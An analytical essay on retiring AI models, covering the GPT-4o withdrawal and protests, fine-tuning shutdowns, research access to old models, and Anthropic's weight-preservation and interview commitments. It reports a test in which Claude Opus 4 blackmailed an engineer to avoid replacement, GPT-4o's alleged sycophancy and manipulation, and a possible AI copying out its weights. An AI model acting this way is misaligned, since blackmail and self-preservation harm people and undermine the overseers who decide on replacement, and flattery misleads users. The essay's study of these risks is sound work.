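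These figures describe only people who posted in protest, and most GPT-4o users may not have noticed the change. But the study shows that "emotional attachment" is too narrow a description of the protest, since almost three-quarters of the posts expressed no such bond.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, which gave users 15 days. The company argued that its newer models offered more control over warmth and tone, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let OpenAI concentrate on the models most people used. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement accused the company of breaking its promises, including one to give "plenty of notice".

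The 0.1% figure is less informative than it looks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates that it could mean about 100,000 people a day, assuming 100 million daily users. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying users, so if one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. The figure also doesn't measure how much each user stood to lose.

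It is also unclear how much money the withdrawal saved. OpenAI kept most versions of GPT-4o running in the API for at least another eight months, so it still had to maintain the model. It withdrew one version, chatgpt-4o-latest, from the API on February 17, which may have freed some capacity. Business customers could keep using GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Users' existing conversations continued with newer models.

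### Whether GPT-4o was unsafe to keep

OpenAI did not give safety as a reason for the retirement, though it had grounds to. In April 2025, the company had rolled back one version of GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. On November 6, 2025, lawyers filed seven lawsuits in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese website that records corporate misconduct, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and promised to review them.

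More lawsuits followed, including eight by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in a single week of October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Many of the states' claims resemble earlier ones against the social media company Meta, so they concern OpenAI's broader conduct, not just one model.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the app where vulnerable people talked to it long before removing it from the API. That order fits a concern about safety or legal liability, but it fits the reasons OpenAI gave equally well. Only OpenAI's internal records could show which mattered more.

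Some evidence suggests that the successors handle distress better. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that clinicians had compared answers from GPT-4o and the updated GPT-5 in difficult conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from GPT-5, depending on the subject. OpenAI chose the conversations and defined what counted as undesirable, so an independent test would be more convincing.

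*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) is one attempt at such a test, a clinical comparison of several generations of GPT models. As its title indicates, it disputes the protesters' belief that the newer models had lost empathy. The paper also cites a researcher who sees the protest as a warning that a model that is very good at responding to people's emotions may lead them to oppose its withdrawal, even if the withdrawal is justified.

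That possibility deserves serious attention, but it doesn't justify dismissing every objection. A user who reports that GPT-4o helped with creative work may be right, whatever the source of the attachment. Comparing answers also leaves out the effect of the withdrawal. Anyone who stops using ChatGPT won't benefit even if GPT-5.2's answers are better. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, expects some people to grieve as they would for a friend, because they are losing the support they relied on.

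OpenAI could have measured this effect by withdrawing the model in stages. It could have randomly chosen which users lost GPT-4o in February and which in March, then compared the two groups' use of the service and asked volunteers how they were coping. Longer notice would also have given people time to save what they valued and find other support.

Some users tried to keep GPT-4o by collecting its answers through the API and training their own models to imitate them. An imitation running on a home computer has none of OpenAI's filters or monitoring, so the abrupt withdrawal may have made these users less safe.

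### The case for keeping old models available

Providers have reason to keep old models even if nobody is emotionally attached to them. People spend money and effort building on a model at the provider's invitation, and they lose that investment when the provider withdraws the model. Everyone also loses the chance to examine the model again. The people who suffer these losses have no say in the decision. If the provider could avoid most of the harm at a modest price, it should.

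Retiring a model hurts customers with unusual tasks most. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, one developer reports that a small Gemini 2.5 model was the only one that reliably performed a task in an app, and that the newer Gemini 3 Flash gave false answers 90% of the time. This is a single unverified report, but it fits the negative flips described earlier.

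When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down every version that customers fine-tuned from it. A company that spent months preparing examples for GPT-4o keeps the examples but loses the fine-tuned model on January 14, 2027. It can't train a new version at OpenAI, which stops accepting new jobs from its remaining fine-tuning customers on January 6. It would have to move to another provider or an open-weight model, then test everything again.

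Providers have no technical need to retire a model's fine-tuned versions at the same time as the ordinary one. Under its terms, Microsoft plans to run customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 until October 14, 2027, a year after it retires the ordinary version on Azure. This gives those customers a year to build and test a replacement.

When a model is retired, researchers can no longer repeat or extend their experiments on it. Nobody outside Anthropic can now prompt Claude Sonnet 3.5, one of the older models in the Appen study discussed earlier. The comparison of nine model updates included Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic will retire on January 22, 2027. After that, outsiders won't be able to run the same scenarios on it with a better judge or more attempts.

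Access to retired models matters for safety as well as research. Evaluators need the old model to show that a new one has regressed, or to find out whether a newly discovered danger was already present. When Anthropic first tested for automated influence campaigns in 2026, it could run the test on its earlier models because it still had them. An independent evaluator could have done so only while those models were in service.

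Finally, Anthropic lists among the downsides of retirement that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences, and calls this its most speculative reason. Nobody knows how to establish whether a language model has experiences. Even a small chance that it does may justify an inexpensive precaution such as storing the weights, which costs little compared with running the model. Storing them also lets the company restart the model later, which deletion would make impossible.

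Willison, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, can't take seriously the idea that Claude Opus 3 has morally relevant preferences about leaving service. He describes current models as "a stateless bag of floating point numbers" that providers copy and shut down a billion times a day. He still fully supports archiving the weights. Their research value is enough to justify keeping them, so people can support the policy even if they disagree completely about the model's interests.

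### Models that act against their own replacement

Another reason for care, according to Anthropic, is that some models have behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. In the best-known example, described in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. It had access to emails showing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. Even when the emails said the replacement was more capable and shared its values, the model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs.

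The testers had deliberately left the model only two choices, blackmail or acceptance. When other options were available, Opus 4 strongly favoured ethical ones, such as arguing for its continued use. The result shows that the model could resort to blackmail, but the 84% rate is weak evidence of how often it would do so in a real retirement. In most real cases the model would have neither the information nor the means, though an agent with access to a company's email might have both.

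Anthropic responds partly by training models to react differently to retirement and partly by changing what retirement involves. If a company preserves the weights and has a record of doing so, a model has less reason to react against being retired. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, adds that later models will learn from their training data how companies treated earlier ones.

In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom considers it dangerous to preserve a model's weights because a policy of deleting them might provoke the model into harmful behaviour. He argues that developers who adopt any policy for this kind of reason should never have deployed the model. He accepts the other reasons for preservation, including some precaution about the model's welfare.

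His objection is sound as a rule for deciding what to release. A developer that knows its model may blackmail people should fix the model rather than rely on keeping it content. But developers don't find every such tendency before release, and giving a model fewer occasions to act on one takes little effort. A developer can do both, provided nobody counts the promise as a safeguard.

It is also unknown whether the promise has any effect. Anthropic could test this by repeating the blackmail scenario with one change, an email explaining that the company will preserve the model's weights. If the model still made threats at least as often, this argument for preservation would be much weaker, and the policy would have to rest mainly on the others.

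### Anthropic's commitments and Claude Opus 3

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of later models that it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to keep the transcripts with a report. Anthropic will record any preferences the model expresses about future models, but it did not promise to act on them.

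Anthropic first tried the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's answers about its retirement were broadly neutral and included suggestions that the company standardise the interviews and give more help to users who valued a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a page of guidance for people moving between models.

Critics doubt that such interviews reveal much. Several people whom Mowshowitz quotes had heard Sonnet 3.6 respond much more emotionally, and some suggested that outside interviewers would get different answers. Mowshowitz cautions against treating either set of answers as the real one, since a language model adapts to the setting. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* acknowledges that context can bias the responses. Asking the same questions in many settings would at least show which answers are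 consistent.

Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying users of its app and, on request, through the API. The company chose it because many users and researchers found its character distinctive. In its interview, the model expressed an interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works" outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog, and the model agreed.

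The result was *Claude's Corner*, a newsletter planned to carry weekly essays by Opus 3 for at least three months. Anthropic reviews each essay and posts it by hand without editing it. The company admits that this may sound whimsical, and it has not committed to doing the same for other models.

Continued access to Opus 3 is more important than the newsletter. Researchers who need the model can still use it, and Anthropic doesn't have to serve it at the scale of a current model. But one model chosen for its popularity is a poor sample, because studying how safety changes between versions also requires access to less popular models.

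Outsiders can't use preserved weights until the company runs them, and Anthropic's promise to preserve weights lasts only as long as the company does. Mowshowitz suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights if the company closes. OpenAI's deprecations page doesn't cover what happens to the weights of retired models. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether the company keeps or deletes GPT-4o's weights.

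Haggstrom also objects to making the promise without exceptions. He argues that if a model turns out, months after release, to be extremely good at designing biological weapons, the company should be able to destroy it, because thieves might steal the stored weights or an AI system might copy them out. A reader of his article proposes keeping such a model offline in a secure facility for study and deleting it after a set period. Both proposals would require an exception to the published commitment. Anthropic could add one for models above a stated level of danger, decided by people outside the product team, without weakening the promise for other models.

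### The cost and risk of continued service

The main objection to keeping old models available is the cost. Mowshowitz accepts that keeping every model fully available would be impractical. He distinguishes the work of keeping an old model compatible with new systems from the cost of having it ready to answer. A provider must either keep a copy running when nobody is using it or make people wait while one starts up. He doesn't know the total cost even to within a factor of ten, but he still thinks companies should preserve some access to their major models, at a higher price and lower speed if necessary.

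Users need different levels of access to a retired model, which makes the cost of keeping it easier to manage. A researcher can usually wait an hour for an answer. A provider could load the model for one day a month and run everyone's stored requests together. If keeping the model ready all month costs $50,000, one day would cost about $1,700, plus the work of keeping the software compatible. A company whose product depends on the model needs it all day, but can reasonably pay for that. OpenAI already offers some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown, so they can keep using the model if they pay for it.

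Releasing the weights would shift the cost of running the model to users. Some of Anthropic's critics asked for this, but Mowshowitz rejects it because it would expose the company's trade secrets. Releasing weights is also irreversible.

The more serious objection to keeping an old model available is that it may lack safety protections that its successors have, and people may choose it for that reason. Some GPT-4o users disliked the newer models partly because OpenAI had added measures to detect possible health problems and discourage close relationships with the chatbot. If the old model stays available, the people those measures are meant to protect are among the most likely to avoid them by using it. As other users left, the average risk per remaining user would then rise.

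Putting new safeguards around the old model would work less well for GPT-4o than for a model misused in cyberattacks, because the warmth its users valued is hard to separate from the flattery that may have harmed some of them. A filter that removed the flattery might leave users with a model they no longer wanted.

The risk also depends on who has access. A laboratory that runs GPT-4o on fixed test prompts exposes nobody to emotional harm, and neither does a company that uses it to sort invoices. The case for withdrawal is strongest when the public can have open-ended conversations with the model. If a provider has evidence of serious harm from such conversations, it should act quickly and publish the evidence so that users can tell a safety decision from a commercial one.
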